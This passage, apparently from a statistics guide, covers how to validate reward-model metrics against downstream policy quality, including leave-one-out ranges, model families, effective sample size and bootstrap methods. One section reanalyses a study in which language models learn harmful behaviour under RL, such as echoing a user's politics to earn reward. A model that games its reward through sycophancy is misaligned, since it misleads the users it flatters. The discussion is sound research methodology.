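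The new test should start with a written prediction. *R-Align* reports static scores for several open models that it did not use to train policies, and the two metrics rank some of them differently. Qwen3-4B-Thinking has a label accuracy of 72.5% on HelpSteer3, lower than any of the seven models in the panel, but its Fidelity Score of 47.2% is nearly as high as R-Align 8B's. RM-R1-DS-32B has a label accuracy of 73.2%, slightly above R-Align 8B's, but a Fidelity Score of only 36.1%. If the Fidelity Score predicts policy quality better than label accuracy does, training with Qwen3-4B-Thinking should produce a clearly better policy than training with RM-R1-DS-32B.

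Such a test should also include reward models with high fidelity and low accuracy, and the reverse. In the current panel, R-Align 14B ranks first on both, so either metric would have predicted its success.

### The leave-one-out range

Researchers can calculate the leave-one-out range without new experiments, as long as they rank the remaining models again each time they remove one. The table shows all the resulting coefficients for the HelpSteer3 scores in *R-Align*, again with the inferred value for RRM-32B.

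| Model left out | r, label accuracy | r, Fidelity Score | ρ, label accuracy | ρ, Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| R-Align 14B | −0.12 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| R-Align 8B | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RLVR 14B | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| RLVR 8B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
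| RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The correlation for label accuracy depends heavily on two models. It is high without RRM-32B, but Pearson's r is slightly negative without R-Align 14B, the best model. The correlation for the Fidelity Score changes much less, and the score loses its advantage in ρ over label accuracy only when RRM-32B is left out.

A good report names the models whose removal produces each end of the range, so readers can judge whether those models are unusual. For label accuracy, the report could read: "ρ = 0.49, n = 7; leave-one-out range 0.17 (without R-Align 14B) to 0.81 (without RRM-32B)." For a comparison of two metrics, the range of the difference is more informative than two separate ranges. The Fidelity Score's lead in ρ is 0.33 with all seven models and varies from −0.10 to 0.59 when the same model is removed from both rankings.

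One model can also change the correlation substantially in other published results. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the ρ for best-of-N is 0.257, but it ranges from −0.3 to 0.7 when each model is left out in turn. It is lowest without the 7B InternLM2, which the benchmark correctly ranked first, and highest without the 1.8B version, which the benchmark wrongly ranked last. For the nine reward models studied by Frick and colleagues, the Pearson correlation between mean accuracy and Arena rating falls from 0.60 to 0.33 when Athene 70B is removed.

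The leave-one-out range is a diagnostic, not a confidence interval. Any two reduced panels share all but two of the original models, so their coefficients vary much less than those from entirely new panels would. The range for the Fidelity Score's r is 0.90 to 0.99, while its 95% confidence interval by the Fisher formula is 0.68 to 0.99. For label accuracy, the confidence interval is −0.53 to 0.88, so even the reported coefficient of 0.366 is compatible with a strong relationship.

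A narrow range can be especially misleading in a very small panel. If two rankings of five models agree perfectly, removing any one model leaves ρ at 1, so the range is 1 to 1, but the population correlation is still not known exactly. In large panels, the range is narrow because one model's influence is inversely proportional to the number of models. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that number. With 113 models, one model can change ρ by at most about 0.05, but the confidence interval for a ρ of 0.8 is still 0.16 wide.

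The range can also miss outliers that occur together. If two reward models fail in the same way, removing only one may barely change the coefficient because the other remains. Removing suspicious pairs together is therefore sensible, and a scatter plot with each model labeled makes such pairs easy to spot. Bootstrap resampling, which draws whole panels at random from the observed models, can also reveal an influential model, because the resulting coefficients often form separate clusters depending on whether the panel includes it.

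## Reward models from the same family are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that the reward models in a panel are independent, but many are related. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, the base model, and often train it on public preference data. Reward models that share a base model or preference data tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, so each one adds less information than an unrelated model would. Differences between families can also produce a high correlation even when the static metric ranks the models within every family wrongly.

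### What related reward models share

Two reward models can share a base model, preference data, a training recipe or a tokenizer. Groupings based on these features usually overlap, since a base model comes with its tokenizer and developers reuse a recipe on several base models. There is therefore more than one reasonable way to divide a panel into families.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and each reward model scored every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in its vocabulary as the answer. Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings was positive for every pair of models. The rankings were more alike when two models had the same base model, the same developer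 or a similar size.

Ten models are too few to separate these influences. When Christian and colleagues put all three into one regression with each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard, the leaderboard place accounted for almost all of their effect. The best-fitting regression kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the leaderboard place. However, models from the same family also tend to have similar leaderboard places. The three largest Gemma models are second, third and fifth, and the five Llama models with 8 billion parameters are all between tenth and twentieth. An ordinary regression also treats the 45 pairs of reward models as independent observations, although each model appears in nine of them.

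A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that the base model itself affects a reward model's rankings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with identical settings. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stayed about the same. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

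These experiments concern single words, and two reward models with different values can still have the same accuracy on a benchmark. A preference for answers from related language models affects benchmark scores more directly. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even when the training data were the same. A benchmark whose correct answers all come from one language model could therefore favour a whole family of reward models. This is one reason RewardBench 2 uses answers from many language models.

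The developer can matter more than the base model, depending on the test. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares five reward models, including three that Skywork trained with one recipe on different base models. To test calibration, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then correlated the level that a reward model preferred with whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.27 for a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.18 for Skywork's Qwen model of the same size, so the two Llama models were the most alike. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The two Skywork models then preferred the wrong answer in 31% and 24% of cases, compared with 58% for the Allen Institute's model,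 so the two models from the same developer were the most alike. With five reward models these groupings may be due to chance, but they show why researchers should not assume that the base model alone defines a family.

### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the related models in the panel. It is easiest to derive for a static metric unrelated to downstream quality.

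Suppose a panel of n reward models consists of families of size m. Standardise the static scores x and the downstream scores y so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Two models from the same family have correlated static scores, with correlation a, and correlated downstream scores, with correlation b. Models from different families are independent. The correlation between x and y is then roughly the average of the products xᵢyᵢ, and the variance of their sum is

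Var(Σ xᵢyᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ corr(xᵢ, xⱼ) × corr(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Each model contributes 1 when paired with itself and ab when paired with each of the m − 1 other members of its family. The total is n[1 + (m − 1)ab], compared with n for independent models. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the correlation, which is what one would expect from

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ab]

independent models. With 18 reward models in three families of six and a = b = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.64 = 4.2, so the 18 models count for about 4.3.

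| Panel of 18 reward models | Effective number, a = b = 0.8 | Effective number, a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three families of six | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Six families of three | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Nine families of two | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| No relatives | 18 | 18 |

The formula is rough when there are few families, because it ignores how much the distances between three families vary by chance. A fuller calculation for Pearson's r with normally distributed scores puts the effective number of models, for three families of six models each, between five and six. By chance alone, r has a standard deviation of about 0.46, compared with 0.24 for 18 independent models. If researchers applied the usual 5% test for 18 models, a useless metric would show a significant correlation, positive or negative, more than one time in three.

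Adding models to existing families helps very little. With three families and a = b = 0.8, the formula gives at most 3/0.64 ≈ 4.7, however many models each family has. A single model from a fourth family would help more than a dozen more variants of the first three.

The loss depends on the product of a and b, so n_eff equals n if family membership affects only one of the two scores, for example if the members of a family have similar static scores but unrelated downstream scores. The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and real values can be much lower. Malik and colleagues list the best benchmark scores for 15 combinations of five base models and three sets of training data. The intraclass correlation of these scores, which is the correlation expected between two members of the same group, is an estimate of a. It is about 0.1 if the base model defines the groups and 0.54 if the training data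 do. Both estimates are uncertain, because three of the five base models are versions of the same model and there are only three sets of data. In this collection, though, reward models with the same training data had more similar benchmark scores than those with the same base model.

When families differ in size, (m − 1) in the formula becomes Σm(m − 1)/n, summed over the families. *PRMB* appears to have used nine models, from families of five, three and one. They count as 3.2 independent models if a and b are both 0.8, and as 5.2 if both are 0.5. The RMB panel is less affected. It probably has eight models from six families, which would count as 6.1 and 7.1 for the same values of a and b.

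These numbers apply when there is no true association, and they show how easily chance produces a high coefficient. When the true correlation is high, putting n_eff into the Fisher formula gives only a crude confidence interval.

### A high correlation with every family in the wrong order

In the invented example below, family P has better static and downstream scores than family Q. Within each family, however, the two scores rank the models in exactly opposite orders. As before, d is the static rank minus the downstream rank.

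| Reward model | Static accuracy (%) | Downstream score | Static rank | Downstream rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 80 | 61 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| P2 | 79 | 62 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| P3 | 78 | 63 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| P4 | 77 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Q1 | 70 | 51 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Q2 | 69 | 52 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Q3 | 68 | 53 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Q4 | 67 | 54 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The squared differences sum to 40, so for all eight models ρ = 1 − 240/504 = 0.52. Within each family, ρ is −1. Pearson's r for all eight models is higher, at 0.90, because the gap between the families is much larger than the differences within them. Kendall's τ is only 0.14, because the static metric orders the 16 pairs from different families correctly and the 12 pairs from the same family wrongly.

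*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) shows that when data fall into groups, such as repeated measurements of the same patients, the overall Spearman correlation is approximately a weighted sum of the correlations between and within groups. The weights depend on how much of the variation in each score lies between the groups. In the example, 76% of the variance in ranks lies between the families and 24% within them, which gives 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × (−1) = 0.52.

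A developer choosing between P and Q would do well to follow the static metric, but one who has settled on P and wants the best version of it would do better to reverse the metric's ranking. The panel is also weak evidence that the metric can guide the choice between families, because it contains only one such comparison, and a useless metric would rank two families correctly half the time.

Adding a third family does not solve the problem. If a static metric ranks three families of six models correctly but reverses the order of the models within each family, ρ is 0.78, far above the critical value for 18 independent models. A metric that ordered the families at random would get their order right one time in six.

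### RewardBench 2's PPO experiment

The PPO experiment with 17 reward models by Malik and colleagues shows the same kind of confounding in real data, but here the confounding lowers the correlation. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. It averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, while a version trained by DPO on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from several training settings.

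| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tulu, training data include the Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Based on Tulu, with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Based on Tulu, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

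The nine reward models in the first row produced about equally good policies, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their different lineage. They blame the poor results of the two reward models trained only on Skywork data on a mismatch between the prompts in that data and those used in PPO. They repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

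Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and have the same tokenizer. Grouping reward models by pretrained model would have put them in one family and hidden the difference. The mismatch also seems specific to training, since the three Llama-based reward models gave the strongest best-of-16 results in this panel.

The explanation is plausible but needs a broader test, because it rests on five mismatched reward models and a single starting policy. Other differences between the reward models could also contribute. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether the other kind then has the advantage. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models' preferences for particular writing styles may be partly responsible. They measured how much more likely one language model was to write an answer than other language models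 were, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

#### How deliberately bad models raise a correlation

Malik and colleagues trained three poor reward models as controls by flipping the preference labels in the training data, so that the worse answer was marked as the better one. They do not report a correlation between benchmark score and PPO results, so the coefficients below are calculated from their published scores. "Matched" reward models are those based on Tulu and trained with normal labels on data that include the Tulu preferences.

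| Reward models included | n | ρ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Matched and flipped | 12 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Matched and mismatched | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | −0.04 | 0.72 |

Adding three bad reward models to the nine matched ones changes r from −0.26 to 0.88. With all 17 reward models, the benchmark would appear to predict PPO results well if judged by r, but not at all if judged by ρ. Most of this difference comes from the worst reward model, whose policy scored 38.0, more than 16 points below the next lowest.

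A wider range of static scores raises a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose downstream scores lie around a straight line with a fixed amount of scatter. If the standard deviation of the static scores grows by a factor u, the correlation changes from r to

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For example, tripling the spread raises a correlation of 0.3 to 0.69, although the metric is no better at telling two similar models apart. In the PPO experiment, the three bad reward models increase the standard deviation of the benchmark scores by a factor of 3.2. The correlation changes more than the formula predicts because the points do not follow a single line. Policy quality rises steeply at low benchmark scores and is flat above about 50.

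The three flipped models also affect comparisons between benchmarks. Malik and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human preference part of PPE across the 17 reward models. Without the flipped models, it falls to 0.46.

### Analyses that take families into account

The simplest remedy is to keep one reward model per family. The remaining models are then closer to independent, and the usual tables and formulas apply, but this discards most of the data. Researchers also have to select the models without looking at the downstream scores, for example at random. They can instead average the coefficient over every possible selection, so the result no longer depends on which models were picked, but this doesn't add families. With three families, each coefficient comes from three points, and perfect agreement occurs by chance one time in six.

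Averaging the scores in each family before computing the correlation uses all the data and tests directly whether the metric ranks families correctly. Tu and colleagues use medians, which protect against one extreme member. The correlation again has one point per family, and in small families the median depends heavily on which members the study happened to include. In simulations with 100 groups, far more than the number of families in any published panel of reward models, Tu and colleagues found that their estimates of the between-group correlation were biased when the between-group and within-group correlations were very different.

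Computing ρ separately within each family and averaging the results avoids the confounding in the P and Q example. In three families of six, each ρ has a variance of 1/5 under pure chance, so their average has a standard deviation of √(1/15) ≈ 0.26, close to the 0.24 for 18 independent models. This calculation assumes that family members share only factors that shift the whole family up or down. Under that assumption, an average ρ above about 0.5 would be unlikely by chance. A permutation test that shuffles the downstream scores only within each family can check how likely the observed average is by chance without the normal approximation.

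A within-family ρ applies only to choices between related models, and it requires families of reasonable size. In a family of two, ρ can only be 1 or −1. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the within-family ρ for best-of-N is 0.5 for the three InternLM2 models and −0.5 for the three Skywork models. With so few models, these values are no evidence either way. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the order is exactly reversed among the three Llama-based reward models and between the two trained only on Skywork data. Chance alone would reverse the order of three models one time in six and of two models half the time. Model size can still confound the result, as it may in the *PRMB* panel.

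A mixed model, a regression in which each family has its own random shift up or down, estimates the relationships within and between families together. It needs separate terms for the family's average static score and each model's deviation from that average, because a single slope would blend the two relationships. The regression must also estimate how much families vary, which takes many families. With only three families, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the shifts would run from about half to more than six times the estimate, even if the shifts were measured perfectly. Researchers can replace the random shifts with a separate constant for each family, but the regression then uses only comparisons within families.

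Biologists have the same problem with related species. Two traits may appear together in twenty species only because a common ancestor had both. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between closest relatives instead of the species themselves. For each split in the family tree, his method divides the difference in each trait by the amount of change expected since the split. A tree of n species gives n − 1 of these contrasts, which are independent if the tree is right and the traits drifted randomly. The eight models in the P and Q example give seven contrasts, six within the families and one between them. In all six within-family contrasts, a better static score goes with a worse policy.

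Applying this method to reward models requires a family tree with branch lengths. Model descriptions often name the base model, but there is no agreed measure of how far a reward model has moved from it. A reward model trained on several other developers' data also has more than one parent, which a tree cannot represent. Comparing closest relatives is still useful without the full method. *R-Align* includes two such pairs, one at 8 billion parameters and one at 14 billion, in which the models differ only in their training objective.

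With three families of six, 15 of the 17 contrasts are within families and two are between families. Researchers can therefore use a study of this size to estimate how well a static metric ranks related reward models, if they analyse each family separately. Whether they keep one model per family, average each family or fit a mixed model with random family shifts, they have too little data to test whether the metric ranks families correctly. They can plot the three family averages, but cannot infer from the plot how the metric would rank a fourth family.

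## Bootstrap and permutation methods

The bootstrap and the permutation test use a study's own scores, so they need no formula for the distribution of a correlation. Both recompute the coefficient thousands of times on altered copies of the data. The researcher chooses whether those copies vary the prompts, training runs, reward models or model families, and the meaning of the result depends on that choice.

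### How the two methods work

A bootstrap draws n reward models with replacement from the observed n, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It ranks the drawn models again, computes the coefficient and repeats this, usually 1,000 to 10,000 times. The simplest 95% interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting coefficients.

In the first worked example, the two lists ranking the invented models A to E have ρ = 0.8. If the draw is A, A, C, D, E, the two copies of A share a midrank in both lists and ρ is 0.89, while a draw of A, B, B, D, E gives 0.58. The spread of such values estimates how much the coefficient would vary between panels.

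A permutation test shuffles the downstream scores among the same models. If the static metric has no relation to downstream quality, every assignment of scores to models is equally likely. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose coefficient is at least as extreme as the observed one. If there are no ties and the test includes every ordering, it reproduces the exact null distribution for ρ and τ. The test remains exact when there are ties, where printed tables are only approximate.

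Ten models have 3,628,800 orderings, few enough for a computer to check them all. For larger panels, researchers draw B random shuffles, count the b whose correlation is at least as extreme as the observed one, and report p = (b + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers counts the observed order and prevents a p-value of zero. With 9,999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

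### Systems, inputs or both

A validation study can resample at least two things, the models and the test items, because each correlation comes from a table with models as rows and items as columns. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compares the resampling options for metrics that score automatic summaries. These metrics are meant to reproduce human ratings of summarization systems, so the systems correspond to reward models, the summary metric to the static metric, and the human ratings to the downstream scores.

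Their bootstrap for N systems and M input documents works as follows:

1. Draw N systems with replacement.
2. Draw M inputs with replacement.
3. Fill two new tables, one of metric scores and one of human ratings, using the same drawn systems and inputs for both.
4. Average each row and correlate the two columns of averages.
5. Repeat k times and take the percentiles.

This version is called Boot-Both. Boot-Systems omits the second step and Boot-Inputs omits the first.

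Deutsch and colleagues tested the intervals by randomly splitting each dataset's systems and inputs into halves, computing a 95% interval from one half, and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other. They did this 1,000 times. The table gives the results for Pearson's r with QAEval, a metric that checks whether a summary answers questions about a reference summary.

| Method | Population it describes | TAC'08, 29 systems per half | SummEval, 8 per half | REALSumm, about 12 per half |
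|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot-Inputs | These systems, new inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Boot-Systems | New systems, these inputs | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Boot-Both | New systems and new inputs | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher formula | New systems and inputs, normal scores | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Boot-Inputs has the lowest coverage on all three datasets. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that more of the variance comes from the systems than from the inputs, and recommend Boot-Both because its coverage is closest to 95%.

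However, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation should contain the other half's coefficient less than 95% of the time, because that coefficient has its own sampling error. If the two halves have independent, normal errors of the same size, the difference between their coefficients has a standard error √2 times that of one coefficient, and the interval would contain the other half's coefficient only about 83% of the time. By this standard, the Fisher formula does well on SummEval and REALSumm, where Boot-Both's intervals are too wide, and Boot-Both does well on TAC'08. Boot-Both's intervals may be too wide because the observed averages already contain item noise and resampling the inputs adds more.

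The simulation therefore supports using Boot-Both to predict the next study's result, but it does not show that Boot-Both gives the best interval for the true correlation. Boot-Inputs gives intervals that are too narrow for either purpose.

Boot-Both intervals can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, the 95% interval for Kendall's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 on the 58 systems of TAC'08 and −0.09 to 0.84 on the 16 systems of SummEval. ROUGE-2 would put about 55% of system pairs in the wrong order at the bottom of the SummEval interval, and about 8% at the top.

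In a follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) suspected that unstable rankings had made the interval of −0.09 to 0.84 so wide. They computed the automatic scores on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that humans had judged, and the Boot-Inputs intervals became 51% narrower on average for SummEval and 16% narrower for REALSumm. These intervals hold the systems fixed, so the narrowing reflects a reduction in item noise. They also found that ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human judgement among pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, although researchers often report improvements of that size.

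### How this carries over to reward models

These percentages come from summarization systems and should not be expected to match those for reward models. But the same problem applies to reward models, because an interval computed by resampling only prompts applies only to the models in the panel.

Summarization metrics and human raters score the same summaries, but a reward model's static and downstream tests usually have different prompts. A joint bootstrap should therefore draw one sample of models for both tests and a separate sample of prompts for each test. Within each test, all the models must share the same sampled prompts. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of model rankings, shares prompts this way to preserve the pairing between models, which separate draws for each model would destroy. Only 9,583 of its 10,000 resamples were usable, because in each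 of the others at least one model had not been measured on any of the sampled prompts.

Training adds a third source of variation, since a policy trained twice with the same reward model can turn out differently. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) suggest bootstrapping the test set for each random seed and pooling the results, so that one interval reflects variation from both the test set and the seed. For a correlation, this still leaves the set of reward models fixed.

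Recent papers resample different units. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with different reward judges and resamples the 100 evaluation prompts. The resulting interval is reasonable for the quality of those particular policies, but it does not cover new training runs or other judges. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, resamples tasks for its leaderboard, but for a correlation across 24 or 12 models it resamples the models 10,000 times.

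*FLARE* (2026) ranks eight text-embedding models and reports the leave-one-out range of ρ as a "non-parametric confidence interval". Its widest range is 0.143 to 0.607. For an observed ρ of 0.5 with eight models, the Fisher formula gives an interval of −0.36 to 0.90, which is more than twice as wide, so a reader who takes the label literally will be far too confident in the reported ρ.

### Resampling seeds in the on-policy RL study

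*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* correlates properties of 11 language models, not reward models, with how much harmful behaviour they learn in training. One property is a sycophancy benchmark score, where higher is safer. In the PoliticalQA environment, where a model can earn reward by echoing the user's politics, this score correlates with harmful behaviour at ρ = −0.57. Picking one of three training runs at random for each model gives a bootstrap interval of −0.76 to −0.36. Leaving out one model at a time supposedly gives −0.03 to 0.44. The paper concludes that removing a single model can eliminate or reverse the association.

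It would be natural to explain the clash by the choice of unit, since one method varies the runs and the other varies the models. But the numbers rule this out. The earlier limits on the effect of adding one model also work in reverse: removing one can increase ρ's distance from perfect agreement, or from a perfect reversal, by a factor of at most (n + 1)/(n − 2). Without ties, a coefficient ρ from n models limits every leave-one-out value to

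1 − (1 − ρ)(n + 1)/(n − 2) ≤ ρ without one model ≤ −1 + (1 + ρ)(n + 1)/(n − 2)

and no value can lie outside −1 to 1. With 11 models the fraction is 12/9.

| Correlation with harmful behaviour in PoliticalQA | ρ, 11 models | Bootstrap over runs | Reported leave-one-out range | Possible leave-one-out values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | −0.57 | −0.76 to −0.36 | −0.03 to 0.44 | −1.00 to −0.43 |
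| Model size | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Capability | 0.76 | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.10 to 0.49 | 0.68 to 1.00 |

All three reported ranges lie entirely outside the possible values. Most of the sycophancy range has the wrong sign, since the leave-one-out values must average almost exactly −0.57. Ties in model size would shift the limits only slightly. In the Action Advice environment, the lower ends for size (0.60) and capability (0.78) are also impossible, because the lower limits are 0.75 and 0.87. The other four ranges pass the check.

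The five faulty ranges cannot come from the same 11 pairs of scores as the published coefficients. The cause is unknown but may be a different version of the scores. Until someone recomputes the ranges, the drops to 0.12 and 0.10 are not evidence that the PoliticalQA correlations depend on one model, and the sign change for sycophancy is not evidence of a reversal.

The bootstrap over runs keeps all 11 models fixed. The Fisher formula, which treats the models as a sample, gives an interval of −0.88 to 0.10 for the sycophancy correlation, which includes zero. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, but five of the 11 are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes.

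A bootstrap that picks one run per model uses noisier scores than the three-run averages behind the published coefficient, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. In Therapy Talk, the third environment, the correlation with size is −0.84 and the bootstrap interval is −0.84 to −0.57, so the estimate is at the interval's lower limit. To match a study that averages three runs, each resample should draw three runs per model with replacement and average them.

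An appendix to the same paper fits a regression to 15,636 responses. It resamples whole models, drawing the 11 with replacement 600 times, because responses from one model may be very similar. Resampling models for the correlations too would have given intervals that apply to models beyond these 11.

### What goes wrong in small panels

Models are the right unit to resample in most validation studies, but five to ten models provide very little data for a bootstrap. If order does not matter, n models allow (2n − 1)!/[n!(n − 1)!] different resamples.

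| Models (n) | Distinct resamples | Average number of different models in a resample | Chance that a given model is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 6 | 462 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 7 | 1,716 | 4.6 | 34% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 6.5 | 35% |

Resampling five models with replacement can produce only 126 distinct panels, so 10,000 resamples repeat the same panels many times. More resamples make the percentiles more exact but add no information about other reward models.

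Duplicated models also create ties. Two draws are the same model with probability 1/n, and such a pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant in the uncorrected τ. The average τ over bootstrap resamples is therefore (1 − 1/n) times the observed τ, so an observed τ of 0.6 with five models gives an average of 0.48. Using τ-b largely removes this artefact. For ρ, each resample needs new midranks.

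If two rankings of five models agree perfectly, they also agree perfectly in every bootstrap resample, except for the one in 625 that contains a single model five times, where the correlation is undefined. The percentile interval is therefore 1 to 1, because resampling cannot produce disagreements that are absent from the original panel.

#### Two humps from one outlier

An outlier can split the bootstrap distribution in two. Suppose a static metric orders seven models perfectly, except that it ranks the worst one first, so ρ is 0.25. A resample omits that model with probability (6/7)⁷, or about 34%, and ρ is then exactly 1. In every resample that includes it, ρ is 0.25 or less.

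Enumerating all the bootstrap resamples gives a 95% percentile interval of −0.65 to 1, compared with −0.63 to 0.85 by the Fisher formula. An upper limit of 1 makes no sense for a metric that has already ranked the worst of seven models first. A histogram of the resampled correlations would make this problem obvious, but it is hard to see from the two percentiles alone.

The seven reward models in *R-Align* are a milder case. The ρ for label accuracy is 0.49 with RRM-32B and 0.81 without it. About a third of bootstrap resamples leave out RRM-32B, so they are drawn from a panel with a clearly higher correlation.

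#### Percentile, BCa and Fisher intervals

With few observations, percentile intervals can undercover, meaning a 95% interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap treats the observed models as the whole population, and a small sample tends to vary less than the population it comes from. For a simple mean, the bootstrap standard error is on average at most √[(n − 1)/n] times the true standard error, so with five models it is too small by about 11% or more.

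The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) is meant to improve on this by using different percentiles. It corrects for bias using the share of resampled coefficients below the original, and for skewness using the leave-one-out coefficients. In a small panel, both corrections can depend heavily on one model.

Simulations do not show a consistent advantage for BCa. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) cites a simulation for Pearson's r with normal data in which Fisher intervals had close to 95% coverage, while BCa intervals had about 94% with 10 observations and 93% with 20. In another study it reviews, with 20 observations from a skewed distribution, BCa coverage fell below the nominal 90%, while the percentile interval performed about as well as two other bootstrap methods.

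For rank correlations, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends the Fisher transformation, because plain normal intervals sometimes missed their target coverage in smaller samples with strong correlations. The bootstrap can be a better choice when there are ties. Ruscio found that with ordinal data its coverage for ρ was usually at least as good as that of formula intervals. But bootstrap intervals also need enough observations. In simulations of Spearman's ρ with count data, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that coverage approached 95% only with about 50 or more observations. With ten observations and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, nearly all the methods produced intervals with an average width above 1.

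Two variants reduce the problem of duplicates. The smoothed bootstrap in *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) draws new points around the observed ranks instead of copying them exactly. For ρ, its intervals had more conservative coverage than those of the ordinary bootstrap and were similar in length. *Bayesian Bootstrapped Correlation Coefficients* (Rodriguez and Williams, 2022) uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each model a random weight instead of a whole-number count, so no model drops out completely. Neither variant can add kinds of reward model that the panel lacks.

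For panels of five to ten reward models, the Fisher interval is the better one to report. The bootstrap is still worth running because a histogram of its resampled correlations can reveal an outlier. It can also resample prompts and training runs, whereas the Fisher formula cannot separate these sources of variation.

### Resampling by family

If reward models are related, resampling them one at a time counts nearly redundant models as separate observations. Ferrer and colleagues describe the same problem for speech recordings, where several samples come from one speaker and an ordinary bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. The cluster bootstrap draws whole families with replacement and keeps all the members of each. Its results apply to new families if the observed families are a fair sample. A stratified bootstrap keeps every family and resamples the members within each, so its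 results apply to new models from the same families.

The choice of resampling unit can change a published conclusion. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark whose tasks come from software repositories. The leading tier of its leaderboard contained 13 models when the paper drew tasks from one pool, 12 when it drew them within repositories and 4 when it treated each repository as a cluster. Clustering separated more models from the leaders here, so researchers cannot assume that it always gives a more conservative result.

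With few families, the cluster bootstrap breaks down sooner than the ordinary bootstrap. Three families allow only ten distinct resamples, and one draw in nine consists of the same family three times. In the invented example with families P and Q, half of the draws contain only one family and give ρ = −1, and the other half contain both and give 0.52. The 95% interval of −1 to 0.52 is calculated correctly, but its endpoints are the only two values the bootstrap can produce.

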